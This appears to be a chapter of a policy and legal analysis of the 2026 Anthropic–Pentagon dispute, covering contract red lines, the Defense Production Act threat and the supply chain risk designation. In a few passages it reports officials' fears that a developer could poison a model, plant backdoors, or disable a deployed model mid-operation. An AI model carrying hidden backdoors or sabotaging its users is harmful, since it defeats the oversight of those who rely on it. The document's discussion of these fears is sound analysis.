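On 15 January Amodei sent Michael a detailed explanation of the proposed limits. He wrote that Anthropic had based them on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. Michael called the guardrails "just not workable" and offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). He also rejected any distinction between defensive and offensive weapons, which made it harder to reach an agreement by listing permitted systems.

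By mid-February Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing over contract wording. On 15 February Amodei wrote that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language" (Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026)). He later objected that a Pentagon draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems if it preferred another supplier. A company trying to exploit its customer's switching costs would do the opposite, as SpaceX reportedly did when it raised its price for drones during a war. The offer made it easier for the Pentagon to leave. It also made Anthropic's refusal more credible by showing that the company was prepared to lose the work.

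### The Venezuela raid

In early January 2026 American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader, and used Claude in the operation through Palantir's software. An Anthropic employee then asked Palantir about Claude's role. A senior Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and reported it to the Pentagon, as Albergotti (2026) recounts in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. Anthropic denied expressing any concern and described the contact as routine.

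In a podcast interview reported in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026), Michael said he had wondered what would happen if the software went down, or refused a request, during the next such operation. When he raised this with Hegseth, he said, it was "a whoa moment for the whole leadership", because the Pentagon depended on one supplier and had no alternative.

The district court found that the government's evidence did not show what the employee had questioned, whether Claude's ability to do the job, the legality of the operation or something else. Anthropic took no step to stop the use of Claude, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the end of February that the company had no objection to it. The raid may explain why the dispute grew more bitter, but not the original demand, which the Pentagon had made months earlier.

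### The Pentagon's reasons

In early December, Michael had also asked Amodei whether, if missiles were heading for the United States, Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons would prevent Claude from helping to stop them. People familiar with the administration told Albergotti that Amodei said the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every draft the company had proposed allowed missile defence.

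In a sworn declaration in March 2026, Michael gave a similar account of a meeting on 4 December. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them "in real time" for permission to go beyond a red line. The two accounts may describe the same offer. A company could consider it flexible to grant exceptions on request, while a military customer could take this to mean that it needed a supplier's permission to fight. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage restrictions.

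Michael told Pirate Wires that Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, might leave only 90 seconds to find and hit a missile from space, too little time to rely on human operators. He said Anthropic was amenable on this point.

He objected more broadly to working through exceptions at all. As a Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." Officers cannot foresee every situation in which they might need a tool, and they may not have time to renegotiate a contract when an unforeseen situation arises. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a similar objection, that military operations need tools without built-in limitations.

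Officials also argued that the law already restrained the Pentagon and that a private company should not add its own limits. Hegseth told Amodei that no company could dictate the terms of the Pentagon's operational decisions or object to individual uses. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or deploying autonomous weapons, but wanted Claude for "all lawful purposes".

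Michael was more open about future weapons. He later said he had come to see Anthropic's restrictions as an irrational obstacle to giving swarms of drones and underwater vehicles more autonomy, which China might also do. He wanted a "reliable, steady partner" for that work, according to The Republic. He also feared that a hostile developer could "poison the model", for example by training it to invent false information or ignore instructions.

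The objection to exceptions is the strongest of these arguments. A rule that requires a phone call is useless if there are only 90 seconds to act. But the officer in Michael's example could use Claude without Anthropic's help, because the company had no means of stopping it. The officer would need to call only to comply with the contract, and a clause written in advance could deal with that, as Anthropic's offer on missile defence did.

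Whether Michael's fear of sabotage was justified depends on whether he meant a model already in service or a future one. Anthropic could not have tampered with a copy already in service, and the government eventually stopped relying on that possibility in court. A future version could in theory carry a hidden fault that the Pentagon's tests missed, but so could any other developer's. That risk is more a reason to test new models and keep several suppliers than to reject Anthropic's two restrictions.

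If the Pentagon wanted neither prohibited use, as Parnell insisted, the restrictions barely limited what it did in early 2026, and its case rested on what it might want later and on who should decide which uses were allowed. The argument about who should decide would apply to any supplier with a usage policy, even one whose policy had never obstructed an operation. Amodei maintained that Anthropic's policy never had, and the company told the court that its government customers had only ever praised Claude's performance.

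### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to the account that the court accepted as undisputed, Hegseth said Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he added that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until about five o'clock on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

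Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act (DPA), the 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

The DPA threat was based on Claude being essential to national defence, while the designation would exclude it as a danger. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) presents the two threats as alternatives, but an official told Albergotti that the Pentagon would carry out both. They implied contradictory views of Anthropic, which the court later took as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage.

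The threats were compatible as bargaining moves, however. Compulsion would give the Pentagon what it wanted even if Anthropic refused. The designation would damage Anthropic's business with other customers, worsening the company's outside option in the bargaining formula. A state that doubts whether either threat will work has some reason to make both.

Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he said the company could not "in good conscience" give the access the Pentagon wanted. Fortune (2026) reported that he accepted that choosing contractors was "the Department's prerogative" and hoped it would reconsider. That evening Michael accused him on social media of having a "God-complex" and of wanting to control the military personally.

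### Did embedding cause the renegotiation?

Events up to this point follow the sequence of an obsolescing bargain. The Pentagon accepted the restrictions when Claude was new to it, learned how useful the model was, and then demanded their removal. Anthropic offered to drop most of its restrictions and to allow missile defence. The ban on autonomous weapons also seems to have become a bigger problem for the Pentagon, though this had more to do with its plans for drones and Golden Dome than with anything it learned from using Claude.

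The demand, however, came with a new deployment, GenAI.mil, in which Anthropic had invested little. The Pentagon was setting terms for something it had not yet bought, and it could have kept Claude off the new platform and left the classified work on its old terms. Fortune noted in February that the other three contracted developers were already supplying the platform and Anthropic was not. The dispute came closer to hold-up when Hegseth threatened Anthropic's existing work to win the new clause.

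A change of policy explains the content of the demand better than hold-up does. Hold-up would have singled out Anthropic, but Hegseth's memorandum covered every contract for AI services, including contracts with companies that had not yet sold the Pentagon anything. By late February, officials said, Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work. Michael said he wanted to give all of them "the same exact terms".

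But the memorandum cannot have caused the demand, which came roughly four months earlier. The Pentagon may already have changed its view by September and written it down later, or the argument with Anthropic may have helped produce the policy.

Rival suppliers help explain the timing of the ultimatum. In February the Pentagon still depended on Claude for classified work. "We need them and we need them now," an official told Axios. That dependence should have made it hesitate to force a change, but its alternatives were improving. xAI had recently signed a contract for classified systems, and the Pentagon was speeding up its talks with OpenAI and Google. On 25 February, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Michael, and the two had a rough framework for a deal within a day, according to The Decoder. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Former General sees Pentagon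 painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic* that employees at rival companies saw an attempt to divide the developers.

Competition explains the original demand less well, because none of those rivals could have replaced Claude on classified networks in September. Even in February, one of Axios's sources thought Claude was ahead of them in several military applications, including offensive cyber operations.

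Michael's account suggests that the Pentagon acted because it depended on Anthropic. He described the company as "deeply embedded", partly because it had placed engineers with its customers more aggressively than other AI companies. In the bargaining formula, a high switching cost protects the supplier, but a customer that expects this cost to keep rising may prefer a damaging break now to a worse one in two years. The Pentagon also held a working copy of Claude, which made a break less dangerous in the short run. Embedding could therefore have provoked the confrontation even though it strengthened Anthropic's position. The evidence for this is mostly Michael's own recollection, given a week after the break, when he had reason to defend the decision.

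Hostility between the Trump administration and Anthropic began well before the ultimatum. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" and of trying to bend regulation to its advantage. Anthropic supported an AI safety bill in California while the White House was trying to override state AI laws, and Amodei criticised the administration for allowing exports of AI chips to China. In January Hegseth promised that the department's AI "will not be woke", as Angelo (2026) recalls in *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to ‘woke AI’ startup Anthropic*. A person familiar with the military's work with AI companies told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the administration was looking for ways to get rid of Anthropic "once and for all".

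Michael also had a possible conflict of interest. According to The Next Web, his financial disclosures showed that he held stock in xAI. This is a reason to treat his account of the talks with some caution, though it does not prove that the stock influenced him.

The Pentagon asked friendlier companies for the same clause, and Hegseth told Amodei that he would love to work with Anthropic. Hostility cannot explain either fact, but it does help explain how severe the threats were. The district court saw the government pursue two courses in early 2026, a contract negotiation that stayed respectful and a public campaign that ended in punishment. If the Pentagon had only wanted a supplier without red lines, it could have cancelled the contract, as Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, urged at the time.

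Anthropic's investment in its Pentagon work gave the government little leverage. The 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, and O'Brien reported that the company could afford to lose it. Anthropic later estimated that the designation and the accompanying restrictions could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, at least twenty times the agreement's average annual value. Unlike Chile, which put pressure on the copper companies through mines they could not move, the Pentagon threatened Anthropic's business with customers who had no part in the dispute.

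## The Defense Production Act and the threat to use it on Anthropic

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) if Anthropic kept its two red lines. His other threat, the supply chain risk designation, would push Claude out of the Pentagon, whereas the DPA might have let the Pentagon keep Claude and remove the limits. Courts had never decided whether the DPA allows this. Rozenshtein, a law professor, analysed the threat the next day and concluded that the answer depended on what the government ordered Anthropic to do.

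### What the law lets a president order

Congress passed the DPA in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the American military could replenish its forces quickly. Presidents have since used it in hundreds of ways, some only loosely connected to defence, according to *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* (Schadlow, 2025). The original law had seven parts, called titles. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that Congress let four expire in 1953, ending the powers to requisition property, cap prices and wages, and settle labour disputes. So today's DPA does not let a president confiscate a company's property the way Chile took its copper mines.

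Title I contains the DPA's powers to compel companies. The president can require a company to fill a defence order before its other orders. An engine maker with a civilian and a military delivery due in the same month has to finish the military one first, and the DPA protects it if the civilian customer sues over the delay. The president can also make a company accept and perform a contract it would rather decline, and can allocate materials, services and facilities by deciding who gets them and on what conditions.

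Agencies routinely use the priority power, including for software. But James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has found that the government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Baker, as quoted by Rozenshtein, calls the provision's broad wording the kind that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching".

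Title III lets the government use loans, purchases and subsidies to get companies to produce more. The Biden administration and the second Trump administration both invoked it repeatedly. In October 2026 the Trump administration announced up to $150 million for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). The Pentagon also relied on Title III in 2025 to buy $400 million of shares in the mining company MP Materials, which positioned it to become the company's largest shareholder. Title VII lets the president demand information from companies to administer or enforce the act.

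Under Commerce Department regulations, a company may reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the company's "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the order is for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. It may also reject an order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years, which could protect a model that a developer has built but not released. But the department can direct the company to accept the order anyway.

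Anyone who wilfully disobeys a Title I order risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is far smaller than the escalating daily fines the government sought from Yahoo in 2008. The possibility of prison would worry Anthropic's executives more. According to Rozenshtein, Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher who had studied how the DPA applies to AI, thought Anthropic would most likely have obeyed under protest and immediately asked a court to suspend the order.

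### From steel and ventilators to AI

During the Korean War the government used the DPA to ration aluminium, copper and other materials between military and civilian producers. In April 1952, when steelworkers were about to strike, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. For this, the most famous government seizure of the war, Truman relied on his constitutional powers as president and commander-in-chief rather than on the DPA. The act still allowed the government to requisition property, but the government considered the procedure too slow and cumbersome for the crisis.

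The Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labour disputes five years earlier. Justice Robert Jackson wrote, in an opinion that later courts have often followed, that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will. After *Youngstown*, a president who wanted to compel Anthropic would need a statute that covered the demand, because a general appeal to national security would probably not fill a gap in the DPA.

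The government used the DPA's compulsory powers again during the coronavirus pandemic. In March 2020 President Trump directed his health secretary to use the law to make General Motors accept contracts for ventilators, which the company did not ordinarily produce. General Motors was already preparing to build them, so no court had to decide whether the government could force it to. The Trump and Biden administrations also used the law to redirect vaccines, test kits and other medical supplies. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) handled much of this work and later acknowledged that it may have had too few trained staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

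President Biden first applied the DPA to frontier developers in October 2023. His executive order required companies to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, who held the models' weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Biden's order would have made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the DPA does not apply to AI at all. But the order relied on the government's power under Title VII to collect information, and companies that reported to the government still chose how to train their models and on what terms to sell them. Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which Rozenshtein considers an enormous escalation. Rozenshtein also points out that Republicans had attacked even the reporting rule as overreach.

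### Priority access to Claude

An order for priority access would have been the easiest for the government to defend in court. It would have asked for the same product other customers get, only sooner, and the government already buys software this way. Anthropic would have had little ground to refuse, but it could have filled the order under its usual terms, including the usage policy.

Such an order would not have given the Pentagon what it wanted. The Pentagon and its contractors already ran their own copies of Claude, so they did not have to wait for capacity on Anthropic's servers. Priority might have helped Hegseth get new models within 30 days of release, by putting work on the next Claude Gov ahead of work for commercial customers, but it would not have removed either red line.

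### The same model without the contractual limits

Rozenshtein thought the Pentagon most likely wanted Claude as it was, but without the usage policy. Whether the DPA allows this depends partly on whether Claude without the policy is an existing product or a new one.

The government could say that Claude without Anthropic's two prohibitions is an existing product, because the weights and capabilities would stay the same and only the contract would change. It could then use either the priority power or the allocation power. The allocation power looks more promising, because the statute lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president considers necessary or appropriate for national defence. An order that Anthropic serve the Pentagon on condition that it drop the two prohibitions seems to fit those words.

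Anthropic could answer that its restrictions are part of the service it sells, that no customer gets Claude without them, and that the government would therefore be demanding a new product. Baker notes that FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have read the DPA as letting them make companies accept contracts for products the companies do not ordinarily supply. But Baker thinks that if Congress had intended to grant this power, it "ought to be clearly stated in the law", and it is not.

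The Commerce Department's regulations would help Anthropic refuse an order whether a court treated the usage policy as part of the product or only as a contract term. The Pentagon would be either requesting an item that Anthropic does not supply, namely Claude without the policy, or rejecting the seller's established terms. The government could reply that the terms were not well established, since Anthropic had already written looser rules for national security customers and had offered in the talks to drop most of the remaining restrictions. But the two prohibitions had applied throughout the Pentagon's use of Claude. The Commerce Department could still order Anthropic to accept, and the company would then have to argue that the statute itself does not permit the order.

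Anthropic could also have argued that the DPA exists to manage shortages. According to the Congressional Research Service, a president who uses Title I must find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the military cannot otherwise get it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. A model is not scarce in the way copper is, because anyone who holds the weights can copy them, but the computing capacity that runs it can be scarce. The statute also attaches this test to controls on a material's general distribution in the civilian market, so the test may not apply to an order against one company.

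Bullock says neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government. The order would also have required very little work from Anthropic, unlike the FBI's 2016 demand that Apple write software. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on classified networks, so it could have complied by signing a new clause.

The government could issue the same order to a developer that had never sold the Pentagon anything, so its power under the DPA does not come from the supplier's sunk costs. Embedding could still strengthen the government's case, because the president has to judge that an order is necessary or appropriate for national defence, and that judgement is easier to defend when the armed forces already use the model in secret operations. Becoming hard to replace therefore gives a supplier more bargaining power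 but also strengthens the government's legal grounds for compelling it.

### A retrained model

An order to retrain Claude would have gone much further. To remove any refusals it had trained into the model, Anthropic would have had to train and test a different one, and the result would have been much more like a new product than like the existing Claude under a new contract.

The DPA's definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item, so the government could argue that it covers retraining a frontier model. It could add that Anthropic already performs this kind of service, since it trained Claude Gov to handle classified material. Anthropic could reply that it had never trained a model to carry out mass surveillance of Americans or to run fully autonomous weapons, and that its past work for the Pentagon did not commit it to every other kind of work.

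Anthropic's position would be stronger under the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress when the executive branch claims a power of great economic or political importance. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. The doctrine has less force against the DPA than it would against a vaguer law, because Congress plainly meant the DPA to let presidents direct industry. But Congress wrote the DPA's compulsory powers with factories in mind, and the further an order goes beyond requiring priority for existing goods, the harder it is to show that Congress authorised it.

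The disputes over locked iPhones are the closest precedent for forced retraining. The government would have a stronger legal case than it had against Apple, because the DPA, unlike the All Writs Act, expressly lets it compel production. A court might still be unwilling to make a company build something that fundamentally conflicts with its own product.

Anthropic could also have claimed that forced retraining violates the First Amendment. If a developer's choices about training resemble an editor's choices about what to publish, an order to remove Claude's guardrails would make Anthropic express values that it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some of the choices websites make when they select and rank posts are protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that principle extends. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude would help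 it argue that training is expression. The government could answer that officers using Claude Gov on a closed network would not take its output for Anthropic's opinions, because they would see it as the work of a tool. Legal scholars disagree about whether training is speech, and Rozenshtein regards the question as unsettled.

Forced retraining would also have been hard to enforce, because a court can order a company to deliver a model but would struggle to judge whether reluctant engineers had done their best work. Emil Michael already feared that a hostile developer could poison a model, and he would have had more reason to distrust one that Anthropic's staff had trained against their will.

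### Why the threat did not work

An uncertain power can change a company's behaviour even if the government never uses it. A company that does not know how a court would rule has to weigh the cost and distraction of a lawsuit and the chance of losing, and may prefer to settle. Baker observes that the mere availability of a power can be "sufficient leverage to achieve a result through consultation". Rozenshtein applied this to Anthropic's case, arguing that Hegseth did not need to win in court as long as the threat was credible enough to make the company give way.

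Anthropic refused to give way on 26 February. The Pentagon never invoked the DPA (Axios, *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight*, 2026). Instead, the government designated the company a supply chain risk.

One reason the threat failed may be that a DPA order could have done little to Anthropic beyond what giving in would have done. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer would suffer a loss of 20 by giving up its conditions, counting both the harm it wants to prevent and the trust it would lose. If it refuses, the state issues an order that has a 50% chance of surviving in court, and the lawsuit adds a loss of 5. The expected loss from refusing is then 15 (half of 20, plus 5), so the developer is better off refusing. It should give in only if the lawsuit would add a loss of more than 10. If the state might be bluffing, the expected loss from refusing is even lower.

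The threat of compulsion therefore works best on a company that would rather accept the government's terms than fight them. General Motors wanted to build ventilators and had little reason to go to court over how the government ordered them. Anthropic cared most about the terms. It might even have preferred an order to a voluntary agreement, since it could then have told its staff and customers that the law required it to comply.

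The designation was a different kind of threat because it would punish Anthropic only if it refused. If the designation added an expected cost of 10 in the example, refusing would cost 25 and the developer should yield. Anthropic faced both threats and still refused, which suggests it valued its red lines very highly or expected the courts to protect it from the worst of the punishment.

Baker's claim concerned what a potential power can sometimes achieve in consultation, so this one refusal does not disprove it. Hegseth's ultimatum quickly became public, and a company loses more of its reputation by yielding to a public threat than by compromising in private. There is also no good evidence that the DPA influenced any other company. Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work by late February, but the reports of their agreements do not attribute them to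 the DPA.

The government also had reasons not to carry out the threat. A defeat in court would have shown every other supplier the limits of the power, and an untested power remains useful in later negotiations. By the time the deadline expired, the Pentagon was also close to a deal with OpenAI and needed Claude less than it had a month earlier. But a threat is less frightening the next time if the government does not carry it out, unless it carries out a different threat, as it did here.

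### Renewal and the attempts to change the law

Rozenshtein blamed the confrontation on Congress, which had set no substantive rules for military AI. If legislation had limited autonomous weapons and surveillance, he argued, Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the military, and the Pentagon would have had no reason to make the threat. His argument is more convincing for surveillance, where Dario Amodei complained that the law had fallen behind the technology. It is weaker for autonomous weapons, because a statute could not have resolved Anthropic's main doubt, which was whether its models were reliable enough.

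Congress had an early chance to respond, because most of the DPA's powers expire unless it renews them. It has renewed them at least 53 times since 1950, but they lapsed as recently as October and November 2025. The annual defence act passed that December moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

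On 4 March 2026, days after the dispute came to a head, the House Financial Services Committee considered a bill to rewrite the DPA and extend it to 2031. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents Silicon Valley, proposed an amendment to stop the government from blacklisting companies that refuse to let it use high-risk technology in ways that could harm Americans. The committee rejected it 25 to 16, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026). Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, objected that Congress had not yet settled its position on AI and should not force one into the DPA. The committee's Republican chairman, French Hill, saw the DPA as a law for managing scarcity and did not want to undercut the government's authority. Both offered to keep working with Democrats on AI policy.

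Liccardo's amendment would have done more against the designation than against the DPA threat. *Rep. Sam Liccardo Forces Vote on Pentagon’s Misguided AI Posture* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026) describes the amendment as a ban on retaliation against developers that set safeguards. Such a ban might not have stopped a president from ordering Anthropic to supply Claude without its usage policy.

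The committee approved the wider rewrite by 41 votes to none in April. The rewrite mentions AI only as one of six fields that a new advisory subcommittee would consider, but some of its general provisions could affect a developer. Under it, the president could use the Title I powers only to address a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. This would rule out using them in an ordinary contract dispute, but the limit is weak because the president decides when to declare a national emergency.

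In June Davidson proposed adding the rewrite to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Davidson, 2026) would also let the executive branch waive or revise regulations to speed up the purchase of "critical technologies" under Title I. If that category includes frontier models, the government could waive the rules that let a company refuse orders for things it does not sell. The amendment would raise the maximum fine for disobeying a Title I order from $10,000 to $100,000, which is still a trivial sum for Anthropic, described by Liccardo as a $380 billion company.

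The rewrite had not become law by mid-August, when the Congressional Research Service found no matching bill in the Senate. Congress instead used a stopgap funding law to extend the existing DPA from 30 September to 11 December 2026, with no other changes to the act (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The stopgap passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and became law on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

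Under that extension, a president can still issue the kind of order Hegseth threatened, but only until 11 December unless Congress acts again. The DPA's reach over AI is the same as it was in February.

The defence bill for 2027 could give the Pentagon more control over its suppliers' technology without using the DPA. The House passed its version 216 to 212 in July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*, and in October the two chambers were still reconciling their drafts. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) objects to clauses in both versions that would presume the government has broad rights to use the technical data behind anything a contractor delivers. A contractor seeking tighter control would have to prove its claim by clear and convincing evidence. It is uncertain how such a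 rule would apply to a model's weights or training methods. But because the rule would bind suppliers from the start of a contract, the Pentagon would have less need to compel them later.

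## The supply chain risk designation and the two court rulings

Dario Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February 2026. The next afternoon, more than an hour before Pete Hegseth's deadline, President Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. The Pentagon and other agencies that already used Claude got six months to phase it out. "We don't need it, we don't want it," Trump wrote, but he also threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the phase-out.

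Hegseth posted his own order a little over an hour later. He directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred every contractor, supplier and partner of the armed forces from "any commercial activity" with the company. Read literally, the order would have stopped a firm that sells boots to the army from using Claude to answer customer emails. Under the same order, Anthropic would continue serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

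The formal analysis came after the announcement, in a four-page memorandum that Emil Michael wrote on 2 March while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that new versions could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He wrote that the risk had grown from a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" into an unacceptable threat as Anthropic held out for its terms and took the dispute to the press. Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the department's components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, by 1 September, and to write the ban into current and future contracts.

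### Two definitions of supply chain risk

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Section 3252 applies only to the Pentagon's national security systems, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers federal agencies more generally. Both statutes require the official to find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

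The two statutes define supply chain risk in similar words, but their differences decided the two cases. Judge Rita Lin describes section 3252 in the August ruling of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, and Judge Gregory Katsas describes the 2018 act in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | Section 3252 | 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
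| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| With what effect | To surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise "degrade" the system's function | To surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise "manipulate" the product's function |
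| Where Anthropic had to sue | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling in 2026 | Lin set the designation aside on 27 August | The court upheld the designation on 25 September, by two votes to one |

An American company with a Top Secret clearance is hard to describe as an adversary that might subvert the Pentagon's systems. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". In the 2018 act, "any person" plainly includes Anthropic, so the case under that act depended mostly on the word "manipulate". If "manipulate" means only to control something skilfully, a developer that openly trains its model to refuse a task may be manipulating the model to deny a function.

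Neither statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, and the government's lawyers eventually conceded that he had no legal authority for it. But Hegseth never withdrew the ban, and law firms warned their clients to reconsider their dealings with the company.

Anthropic sued in California on 9 March and brought a separate challenge in Washington. On 26 March Lin suspended the section 3252 designation, the contractor ban and the agencies' compliance with Trump's order while the case continued. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act, which remained in force (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The court did agree that the case needed a quick decision, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’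 designation* (2026) reports.

### Judge Lin's ruling

By the summer the government had abandoned its most alarming claim and was relying on its lack of trust in Anthropic. In March Michael had sworn that the company was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later he swore a new declaration that discussed only the risk from future versions. The government's lawyers then told Lin that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern" and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

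Lin held that this did not meet section 3252's definition, because Congress had aimed the law at covert attacks and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She saw no reason to think that a supplier that was stubborn in a contract negotiation would therefore sabotage its own product.

The procedure was also defective. Pentagon rules required the under secretary for intelligence to write the risk assessment, but Michael, whose job was research and engineering, had written it while negotiating the contract. Hegseth told six congressional committees that no less intrusive measure was available, but he did not say which ones he had considered. An obvious alternative was to cancel the contract and accept Amodei's offer to help remove Claude.

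On due process, Lin found that the government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work without first giving it a chance to respond. According to its brief in the Washington case, Anthropic received Hegseth's letter on 4 March but did not see the determination until 19 March. Lin thought an earlier exchange would have been useful because Anthropic could have explained that it had no access to the Pentagon's copies of Claude.

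Lin's most far-reaching finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. The usage restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon cleared and praised the company. Nobody in the government described it as a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. In his memorandum, Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason for the designation, and Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic.

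Lin ruled against Anthropic on one claim, holding that the company had not shown that Trump exceeded his constitutional powers, but she found that most of the agencies that carried out his order had acted unlawfully.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation under the 2018 act. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical account from a technology trade group, the majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. On that reading, neither word requires a bad motive. Katsas did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*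 (2026).

According to the D.C. Circuit majority, Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. The court noted that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing work for government users. It also held that the dispute over Claude's part in the Venezuela raid had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed. Lin had not drawn that conclusion from the same incident.

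Anthropic argued that it had no backdoor or remote "kill switch". Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This is a better argument than Michael's original one because it does not depend on Anthropic interfering with a copy already in service. A military customer that wants current technology has to keep accepting new models from the same developer.

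However, the Pentagon's own tests should reveal an open refusal before it installs a new model. The argument also applies to every frontier developer. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. If training an opaque model to refuse some requests makes a developer a supply chain risk, the Pentagon could designate any frontier developer, and in practice it would choose the one that had rejected its terms.

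The Pentagon's dependence on future versions of Claude had been Anthropic's main source of bargaining power. The majority treated that dependence as a security risk that justified excluding the company. Being hard to replace could also have counted against Anthropic under the DPA.

Katsas also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every use of Claude by every major contractor. The majority considered any failure to give advance notice harmless because Anthropic later received the government's reasons and answered them. The Pentagon rejected that answer and reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, and Anthropic filed a second petition challenging the new decision (Foretek (2026), in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

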